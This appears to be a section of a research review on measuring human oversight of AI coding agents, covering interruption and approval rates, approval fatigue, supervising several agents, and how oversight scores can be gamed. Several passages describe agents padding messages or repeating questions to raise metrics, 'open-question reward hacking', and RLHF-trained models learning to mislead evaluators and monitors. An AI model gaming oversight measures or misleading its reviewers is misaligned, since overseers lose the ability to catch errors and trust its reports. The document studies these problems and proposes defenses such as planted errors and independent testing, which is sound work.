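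Longer turns alone could raise the share of turns that users interrupt. Suppose a user interrupts once for every 20 minutes of agent work. If turns average one minute, the user interrupts 5% of them. If the same user starts assigning longer tasks and turns average 1.8 minutes, the rate becomes 9%, although the user is watching no more closely. Interruptions per minute of agent work would be a fairer measure.

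The comparison also depends on whether denied requests count as interruptions. A beginner who gets five permission requests per turn and denies 3% of them will deny at least one in about 14% of turns. If those denials aren't counted, switching to automatic approval could raise the measured interruption rate while the user stops the agent less often overall.

The API data are less encouraging, because some form of human involvement was apparent in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are upper limits, since Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

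### Why agents and people stop

Claude also sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct the agent or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To obtain test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had stalled or was doing excessive work | 17% |
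| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Missing context and slowness are the most common listed reasons for interrupting an agent. Only the largest category, with 32% of interruptions, clearly includes corrections, and it combines them with information the agent didn't have. Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, so this category accounts for about 3% of their turns. Some of the interruptions for "excessive" work, and some of the other 32% with no listed reason, may also have stopped real errors.

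A stricter coding scheme would separate these cases. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users of coding agents, counts a message as pushback only if it reacts against the agent's work or claims. This excludes adding information that the agent could not have had, but a question that points out a case the agent's answer fails to cover counts as a correction. Under this rule, the developer in the refund example would have corrected the agent by asking about the last day of the month, but not by asking how long the program takes to run.

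An agent's questions are useful when they give the overseer a real decision to make. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as a planning mode may affect the number of questions. An agent has no reason to ask about a mistake it hasn't detected. The refund agent, for example, asked which database to use but not which dates to include.

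### Objections that are not interruptions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had stopped. Interruptions made up about one in eleven objections. A language model assigned most of the labels, but the gap is too large for small labeling errors to explain. These developers are early adopters, so other users may behave differently.

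These data also include the share of the agent's code that users kept, which is closer to a criterion for oversight quality. Users kept 65% of the lines the agent produced in sessions where it wrote at least 99% of the code finally saved to the project, and 56% in sessions where the person and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure could mean that the agent did better work or that people checked it less.

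An automatic scan for security weaknesses gives some support to the second explanation. In sessions where agents wrote almost all the code, the code introduced about 3.2 times as many weaknesses per line as code written jointly, and 3.8 times as many as code that people wrote alone. The projects may have differed in other ways, and a scanner finds only certain kinds of weakness. Still, an employer who judged work by its acceptance rate would have favored the sessions that introduced the most weaknesses per line.

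### Approval rates and approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked for permission before changing files or running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* adds that approval fatigue appeared within weeks. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

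A high approval rate doesn't prove that an overseer is careless. If three requests in every hundred are dangerous, an overseer who denies exactly those three approves 97%, as does one who denies three at random. As a rough comparison, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak), from the maker of the coding tool Cursor, reports that an AI reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it examines. If a similar share of Claude Code's requests deserved refusal, careful users would approve about 96% of them.

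The argument for fatigue depends on other evidence. Gomes and McPeak also report that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. In a controlled test by Anthropic, people caught fewer planted dangerous commands the more prompts they had already seen. Both companies were promoting an automatic replacement for the prompts, which gave them a reason to emphasize the weaknesses of manual approval.

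People also reject requests more often when the decision is larger. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Some of the plan rejections were probably ordinary requests for changes. A combined approval rate would hide the difference between the two types. Someone who received 100 action requests and five plans, and rejected them at these rates, would have an overall approval rate of 95%.

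As of June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The approval rate leaves out every action that these settings let through.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode, in which a model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. Among sessions that a safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison measures harm rather than activity, but a model graded the harm, users chose their own mode, and flagged sessions are not typical.

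In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. Counts of manual approvals from before and after that change are not comparable, because a user who keeps the default settings now approves far fewer actions manually. Automatic approval is also no longer a sign that an experienced user has chosen to trust the agent.

Companies use "interruption" to mean different things. Gomes and McPeak report that about 7% of chats with Cursor's reviewer lead to at least one interruption, meaning that the software interrupts the person, while Anthropic's figure of 5% to 9% refers to people interrupting the software.

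### Expertise and success in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

Claude rated each user's expertise in the task from three signals: how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. The rating is thus based on the content of users' messages rather than their number. Each novice message led to about five actions and 600 words of output from the agent, while each expert message led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts sent fewer messages for the same amount of agent work, so a measure of close supervision based on message frequency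 would tend to rank novices above experts.

Expertise was associated with better results. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software, Anthropic found "verified success" in 15% of novice sessions and 28% to 33% of those rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. These are the most promising results from usage logs for scoring oversight from transcripts.

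Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user who sounds competent might receive higher ratings on both. Verified success is also a poor measure of oversight. It requires a judgment that the user achieved their aim, plus firm evidence such as passing tests or saved code. The refund session would probably qualify, because its tests passed and the developer accepted the program. Pushback from the user counts as evidence of failure, even when the user has just caught an error.

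Anthropic says it could not observe what happened to the work afterwards. It also suggests that managers' slightly higher success rate may partly reflect their being more likely to tell the agent when they got what they wanted.

### What overseers describe in interviews

Interviews suggest less careful monitoring than the logs do. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched agents in real time, and most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning. They noticed problems through rough cues, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect that close watching seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small. The interviews are from July and August 2025 and predate most of Anthropic's data, so habits may have changed since.

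One developer found that a misdirected agent rarely recovered, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over. In a log, that could look like an abandoned session followed by an unrelated one with no corrections, even though the developer had noticed a problem and acted on it.

The developers also took shortcuts when reviewing finished work. Besides trusting test results, they skimmed, deferred to the agent on unfamiliar technology, and assumed the agent had done what its plan said. People may therefore examine plans closely, as the high rejection rate for plans suggests, but neglect the work itself, which is safe only if the agent follows the plan correctly. In the refund example, a plan to "total each month's refunds" would have looked fine.

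*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a similar problem in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then combine them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

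Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the system, can observe what it does and have real control over it. Full records do not guarantee these conditions. In one study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer a single geography question.

Some of the best checks in the laboratory needed no conversation. To see whether an analysis of walking still made sense, the lead researcher looked at a graph of the fly's left and right legs, which should move in opposite phase. A message log would not record that check. The laboratory was testing agents rather than using them for routine work, so its staff were probably more alert than most overseers. Passi is an author of both the laboratory report and the developer interviews, so their agreement is not fully independent.

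### One person, several agents

How many agents people supervise at once depends on whom researchers ask.

- Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of Claude Code users in its data ran no more than one or two at a time.
- In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which covers seven technical staff at that AI evaluation group, one person averaged at least 2.3 main agents and the others between 1.05 and 1.52.
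- Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several sessions in parallel. Three at once was typical, and one developer had delegated small jobs to 20.

A single session can involve several agents. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the main agent handed at least one task to another agent.

The developers in the parallel-work interviews missed moments when agents had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was doing what. Long and colleagues built a dashboard to help and tested it with 16 developers. Participants completed 63% more tasks in a given time and supervised one more agent at peak. They also reported that it was easier to plan, follow the agents' progress and resume work after a switch. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting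 the agents.

An agent can also produce more work than a person has time to check. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found that long turns with little human involvement added about 11,800 lines of code on average. Long and colleagues cite a speed of 20 to 40 lines a minute for focused reading, so one such turn would take about five to ten hours to review.

Response-time measures designed for one overseer and one agent become hard to interpret when the overseer handles several agents. Suppose three agents request approval at the same moment and the overseer spends two minutes on each request. The lags are two, four and six minutes, an average of four, compared with two minutes for someone who gives a single agent the same attention. Spending only 30 seconds on each request would cut the average to one minute. Recording when the overseer opens each request would help separate waiting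 time from review time.

Initiative entropy measures how evenly the parties share the initiative. It depends on how the analyst divides the record, so it can change even when nobody behaves differently. If an overseer works with three agents in separate sessions, and both parties take the initiative twice in each session, every session scores 1. Combining the sessions gives the overseer six initiatives and each agent two, which lowers the score to 0.90. Under the rule that Shao and colleagues use, adding a fourth agent that only follows instructions lowers it to 0.

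The order of messages is also much less informative in a combined log, because one agent's report may arrive just after another agent's question and be unrelated to it. Separate logs avoid this problem but don't show which agent the overseer chose to attend to first.

It isn't always clear who wrote a message. According to Anthropic's account of auto mode, when one Claude agent delegates work to another, the instruction appears in the second agent's record as a user message. Counting user messages could therefore credit a person with instructions that an agent wrote. METR warns of the same risk, although a check of 100 supposedly human messages from its most advanced user found no obvious mistakes.

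Anthropic doubts that letting agents run and interrupting when necessary will work well once people supervise many of them. That approach depends on noticing when an agent goes off track, which is harder when several are working at once. A more useful log would show every request waiting at a given moment, which one the overseer opened, and how long the rest went unanswered. A script could then find neglected requests, but judging whether the overseer was right to leave them waiting would also require knowing which agent was making a serious mistake.

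## What happens when the measures become targets

In most of the studies described so far, nobody benefited from a high communication score. That changes once an employer, a developer or a regulator rewards it. An overseer whose pay depends on the score can change what they type and when they click. An agent whose training rewards the score can easily change its messages in every session. A company that publishes the score can change the software settings, the time window or the choice of sessions without changing the overseer or the agent.

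### Raising each score without better checking

The changes below all apply to the refund log. None of them would make the developer more likely to notice the missing refunds.

| Score | What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's share of the messages | The agent splits each of its messages in two | 5 of 15 (33%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Anticipation ratio towards the overseer | The agent adds ten "still working" updates | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | 11 ÷ 2 = 5.5 |
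| Anticipation ratio towards the overseer | The overseer asks one question instead of two | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| Approval lag | The overseer reads email for two minutes before clicking | 4 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Determinism | Both parties send a short message every minute | 67% | 98% |
| Determinism | The company uses 30-second windows instead of one-minute windows | 67% | 79% |

Asking fewer questions to improve the ratio is worse than adding harmless padding, because the developer might drop the question about whether the totals match, which was the closest they came to finding the error.

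Setting a moderate target for determinism would not help much. If the agent alone sends a message every minute, determinism falls from 67% to 57% even though the overseer has done nothing differently. That is closer to the 46% to 48% of the better drone crews.

People can game lag in both directions. An employer who rewards quick responses encourages people to approve immediately, and one who sets a minimum review time encourages them to wait. A vendor could also truthfully advertise a shorter lag even if its product doesn't help people find more errors. For example, people who used the new display tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found errors about 15% faster, but they didn't find more of them.

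### Stopping the clock early

Ambulance services in the UK had a target of reaching 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that only England met it. England was also the only UK country that made the target part of a public rating, under which failing services were "named and shamed" and their chief executives could lose their jobs.

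Ambulance services responded faster under pressure, but part of the improvement came from how they stopped the clock. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, the first vehicle to arrive stopped it, even if that vehicle was a motorbike and the patient needed to go to hospital. One in four patients who needed hospital treatment therefore had a further wait that the target did not measure. The National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* adds that services more often sent several vehicles to the same incident, making millions of unnecessary journeys.

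An overseer could also shorten the measured lag with an automatic reply. Suppose an agent reports a problem at 2:00, the overseer's software answers "looking into it" one second later, and the overseer fixes the problem at 2:40. The lag is one second if it is measured to the first reply, and 40 minutes if it is measured to the fix.

The ambulance service changed its rule so that the clock stops only when the most appropriate response arrives, as the Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* explains. An equivalent rule for an overseer would work for planted errors and problems the agent reports, but not for silent defects.

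### Scoring questions against hidden gaps

Padding works because the simple scores don't depend on what a message is about. A stricter method is to list in advance what the agent needs to know and give credit only for questions that would reveal it. The most developed example is HiL-Bench, a test of AI agents from the company Scale AI, described in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026). It scores the agent's questions, but the same arithmetic applies to the overseer's.

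The researchers took 300 programming and database tasks that leading models could usually solve, and put three to five gaps in each task's instructions. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary fact is missing. For example, one task is to count "quick pit stops", but the instructions don't define how short a quick stop is. The other gaps are ambiguous instructions (36%) or contradictory ones (22%). Human reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing or searching.

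Most gaps become apparent only when the agent starts working. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description. The agent questions a simulated human, a language model with a list of the gaps. If a question targets a gap, the simulated human supplies the missing information, and otherwise it replies "irrelevant question".

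The score, Ask-F1, combines two figures:

- Precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions
- Recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The last line is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either figure is low. In the researchers' own example, a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4 ÷ 50, or 8%:

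Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ (0.08 + 0.80) ≈ 14.5%

An ordinary average would have given 44%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%.

Trinh and colleagues also closed some obvious loopholes. A very broad question counts as irrelevant, and a question that touches several gaps earns credit for only one, so an agent cannot succeed by asking the human to clarify everything.

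### The results in April 2026 and since

In April 2026, four leading models did poorly when they had to decide for themselves what to ask. The table shows their Ask-F1 and the share of tasks they solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database: Ask-F1 | Database: solved | Programming: Ask-F1 | Programming: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 39.3% | 29.9% | 9.4% |
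| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5% | 35.3% | 41.1% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 17.3% | 35.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 22.3% | 5.3% | 33.2% | 2.0% |

With all the information supplied at the start, the same models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the programming tasks.

Trinh and colleagues describe the quality of an agent's questions and its success as tightly linked. In the database tasks, Ask-F1 and success rate rank the models identically. In the programming tasks, however, the model with the lowest Ask-F1, Claude Opus 4.6, solved the most. It found about as many gaps as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 26% of its questions were relevant. Irrelevant questions waste the human's time without making the solution wrong, so an agent can score badly and still succeed. Four models are too few to measure the relationship, but the programming results show that even a carefully built score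 like Ask-F1 can't simply replace a measure of success.

Models have improved a great deal since then. In early December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* had Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3, Grok 4.7 at 76.0 and GPT 6 Astra at 65.3. These figures appear to be percentages of tasks solved, not Ask-F1, because the figures for several older models nearly match the percentages of tasks solved in the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception, with 38.3 on the leaderboard and 24 in the paper, so the conditions may have changed. Even going by the higher figure for Opus 4.6, the best models now solve about twice as many tasks as it did.

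Without newer Ask-F1 figures, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better questions. Developers could also have trained on the 200 tasks that Scale published, which is a reason to keep the other 100 private.

Agents still often asked too little in a different test published in October. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents vague requests on a simulated phone, such as a request to book the user's usual restaurant that didn't state a time. The best agent obtained about 44% of the details that only the user could supply. Between 60% and 77% of the agents' questions were for details they needed and did not yet have. Adding a compulsory stage for questions helped the agents obtain more details and complete more tasks, but more of their questions were unnecessary.

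The wording of an agent's instructions can also change how often it asks questions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) told coding agents that they had to ask questions, that they would fail if they didn't, and that they must not infer answers from the code. OpenAI's Codex went from asking 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7, and from solving 7% of the tasks to 53%. Anthropic's Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and reached 12%. The extra questions were clearly useful for Codex, so a sudden rise in questions is not always gaming. But if a company reported only the rise, its customers couldn't tell whether the extra questions were useful or a way to game the measure.

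### Repeating a good question

Ask-F1 prevents gaming by spamming irrelevant questions but not by spamming relevant ones, because the published formula counts every question that targets a gap, including a gap that an earlier question has already resolved. The researchers' claim that it "architecturally prevents gaming through question spam" is therefore only partly true.

Suppose the agent with 50 questions asks one of its four useful questions another 50 times, in different words each time. Now 54 of its 100 questions are relevant, so precision rises from 8% to 54%, while recall stays at 80%. Ask-F1 rises from 14.5% to 64.5%, although the human must answer twice as many questions and the agent has learned nothing new.

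One more relevant question raises precision from r ÷ n to (r + 1) ÷ (n + 1) if any of the earlier questions were irrelevant. Recall limits the gain, so an agent that has resolved only one of five gaps can't score above 33%, however often it repeats itself.

Ning and colleagues use a definition of precision without this flaw. They divide the number of different details obtained by the total number of requests, so a repeated request lowers precision. By that definition, the agent with 100 questions has a precision of 4% and its harmonic mean falls to 7.6%, so the same behavior now hurts its score instead of helping it.

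### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions. They did not use Ask-F1 itself as the reward, because it gives one figure at the end and little guidance on the way. The agent instead received:

- +0.3 for a question that targets a gap
- −0.1 for a question that is irrelevant or repeats one already resolved
- at the end, the share of all gaps that it had asked about

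The penalty for repeats removes the loophole in the formula, since 50 rewordings would cost the agent 5 points. The step rewards also determine how sure the agent should be before it asks. If p is the chance that a question is relevant and new, the average reward for asking is:

0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.4p − 0.1

Counting only the step rewards, asking a question has a positive expected reward when the probability p that it is relevant is above 0.25.

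The reward for coverage lowers the threshold for asking. In a task with four gaps, asking about a new one adds 0.25, so a successful question is worth 0.55 in total. Asking then raises the expected reward when p is above 0.1 ÷ 0.65, or about 15%. An agent that finds all four gaps with 20 questions scores 1.2 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.6, compared with zero for asking nothing, even though 16 of its questions were useless.

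Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on who is answering. The simulated human never gets tired or starts replying without reading, but people do when they are repeatedly asked for permission. A developer who wanted to protect an overseer's attention could raise the penalty. At −0.3, for instance, the threshold on the step rewards would be 50%.

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 tasks of one type and tested it on 30 others. Precision, recall and the number of tasks solved all rose, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks and vice versa. So rewarding a measure does not always ruin it. In this case the agent could earn most of the reward only by finding gaps, and could solve a task only by resolving all of them.

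### Work without a list of gaps

That link depends on a list that the researchers wrote. In ordinary work nobody has such a list, because if the developer had known that the date range was unclear, they would have specified it. Without the list, nobody can calculate recall or tell with certainty whether a question is relevant.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question according to how much the reply raises the probability of the correct final answer, which requires a known answer but no list of gaps. *Asking What Matters* (2026) combines four equally weighted scores: whether the question is new, whether it differs from the agent's other questions, whether a user could answer it, and whether it concerns something that matters for the task. A vague question that anyone could answer scores well on one measure but badly on another, so simple tricks earn less reward.

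Rewarding agents for getting information creates a problem that *InfoPO* (2026) calls "open-question reward hacking". An agent can ask something like "Could you tell me more?" and get a long reply that changes what it does next but doesn't contain the fact it lacked. To look for this, *InfoPO* compares such questions with questions about a specific item, such as an order number, that get equally long replies.

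Applying Ask-F1 to the overseer's own checks would create a different problem, because most of an agent's work is sound and so most good checks find nothing. If an overseer checks three risks in each of 500 tasks and catches the agent's one serious error, recall is 100% but precision is only 1 in 1,500, so the score would be about 0.1%. The overseer could raise it by checking less. Precision makes sense for interruptions that take up someone else's time. For overseers, the better measure to pair with recall is the share of sound actions they needlessly block.

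### Training on human approval

Many developers already train models on a simple measure of human judgment, which is whether people approve of the output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's programs, or its answers to questions about a story, were correct. RLHF made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong work rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

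A later re-examination weakens this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the original code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible, and the model being trained could do little except guess and argue well. When they reran the original setup, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

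They then supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They reran only one of the original settings and did not repeat the study with people, so the result for human evaluators remains uncertain. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and object only to using the original experiment to measure how strong the effect is.

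Together, the two papers suggest that what the approver can see matters a great deal. The reward model without the story is like an overseer who reads only the agent's summary. An agent trained on the approval in the refund example would get the same reward for the faulty program as for a correct one, and a higher reward for a more reassuring summary. More generally, an agent trained on any monitor's verdicts may learn to mislead the monitor instead of behaving better.

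### Planting errors in real work

Seeded errors are the most direct defense, because they measure errors caught instead of signs of activity. Airports have used them for years. X-ray machines add images of guns and bombs to scans of real luggage, and the system records whether the screener reports them. This increases how many threats screeners see, gives them feedback, and identifies screeners who miss too many. At many airports under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

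The planted images do not always look real, so screeners may learn to recognize the test images instead of real threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 such images from one European airport. Screeners there had detected 88% of the planted threats. But 34% of the images showed the object in an impossible position or in a place where no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for objects added to loose items in a tray and 8% for objects added to a bag.

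Overseers of AI agents could learn the same trick if the planted errors looked different from the agent's own. A person who writes a bug by hand might leave a comment in an unusual style or change a single line in an otherwise finished file. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used a language model to write 36 errors into a paper that an agent had produced, then asked expert reviewers to find them within an hour. Errors written this way may be harder to tell apart from the agent's own, but planting mostly easy ones would still inflate everyone's score.

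The test also needs to include sound work, because a detection rate alone hides false alarms. *EverydayBench* (2026) tested AI judges, not people, but it illustrates the problem. Its full system detected 428 of 472 planted faults (90.7%) and also flagged 14 of 120 unaltered items (11.7%). If 1,000 real items contained two errors, a judge with those rates would probably find both and wrongly flag about 117 other items.

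An error planted in live work must not be able to do harm. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests occasionally inserting a proposed action that is wrong but benign, and intercepting it before it takes effect. For example, a bank's agent might ask to send a statement to the wrong department, and the software would discard the action even if the reviewer approved it. This method covers errors that appear in a single request. It would be harder to plant a silent defect in a large program and be sure of removing it before anyone used the program.

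Testing with only a few planted errors limits what an employer can conclude. If an overseer catches 16 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. A test of that size can identify someone who catches almost nothing, but it is too imprecise for ranking competent colleagues or setting their bonuses. If the tests also make overseers more alert, that is partly a benefit for the employer, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the tests continue.

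### Who runs the test

Even a good test can mislead if the organization being judged also runs it. The US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2016) describes a case of this among airport screeners. Local staff of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had people carry prohibited items through checkpoints and recorded how often screeners stopped them. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to run the same tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse than in the local tests, and officials concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high.

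The gap could have arisen without anyone cheating. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers the screeners would not recognize. The gap narrowed over the following six months, which officials attributed to closer contact between headquarters and the people running the local tests.

Missing results can distort a total just as much. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent in no data from the projected threat images. TSA blamed new equipment and machines that could not upload results automatically. In October 2016, according to GAO, TSA issued new procedures for collecting the data. If the missing sites are worse than the others, the reported average is too high, whatever the reason for the gap. For example, if 86% of a company's sites caught 65% of planted errors and the 14% that sent no results caught 30%, the company would report 65% when the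 true figure was about 60%.

Hsu and colleagues propose showing the source of each claim about a financial institution's agent by separating what the institution states, what it has tested itself, and what an independent assessor has tested in the institution's own systems. An independent assessor is the natural remedy for the airport problem, but an assessor that the company chooses and pays may still prefer easy errors.

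### Combining approval time, edits and rejections

Hsu and colleagues also propose checking whether a human approval step is real by measuring how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject the agent's proposals, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. If the log shows people approving by reflex, the institution could no longer claim that a person approves every important action. The agent would move up to the next level of autonomy, at which it handles a whole task and asks for help when uncertain.

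This idea is appealing because it measures what people do at the approval step rather than how the software is configured. The proposal is a working draft, though, and still needs to be tested against errors that reviewers miss.

Gaming the figures takes more work when they are combined, but it is still possible. An overseer with 100 requests could wait a minute before each click, change a comma in ten requests, and reject five at random. The log would record a typical approval time of one minute, an edit rate of 10% and a rejection rate of 5%. If four of the requests were harmful, the random rejections would stop 0.2 of them on average. Of the four figures in the proposal, only the catch rate for planted errors would reveal the problem.

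The activity figures are more useful for deciding where to look. If an overseer approves long changes in two seconds, that is a good reason to plant some errors in their queue. It also helps to report the figures separately, because in a single total a long approval time can offset a poor catch rate. For agents that must decide when to ask permission, *DelegationBench* (2026) similarly recommends reporting judgment, sensitivity to the format of the question and actual behavior separately, based on 7,800 evaluations of ten models.

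### Keeping the measure out of training

A developer can also leave the score out of the agent's reward and use it only as a check. An agent that isn't rewarded for frequent updates has no particular reason to send empty ones, so its updates stay more informative. The same applies to people if their employer uses the scores to improve the software or the training course rather than to set pay.

A measure is difficult to keep completely separate from an agent's development. A developer who never trains on the measure still selects for it by releasing the version with the highest score. If 20 versions are equally good and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will on average be about 9 points above that version's true level. A second set of tests, used only once after the choice, would give an unbiased score. The measure can also affect training through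 logs, because a later model may learn from sessions in which overseers praised or approved whatever scored well.

Removing the stakes also has a drawback, because people may not try to improve a catch rate that their employer never acts on. Bevan and Hamblin argue that published figures change behavior only when poor performers risk their reputations, and the UK countries that attached no such risk to the ambulance target missed it by wide margins. Somebody who checks nothing can raise turn shares, anticipation ratios, lags and determinism in minutes, so serious consequences are easier to justify for a measure that is hard to raise without catching errors, such as the score on an independent test that mixes realistic planted errors with sound work.
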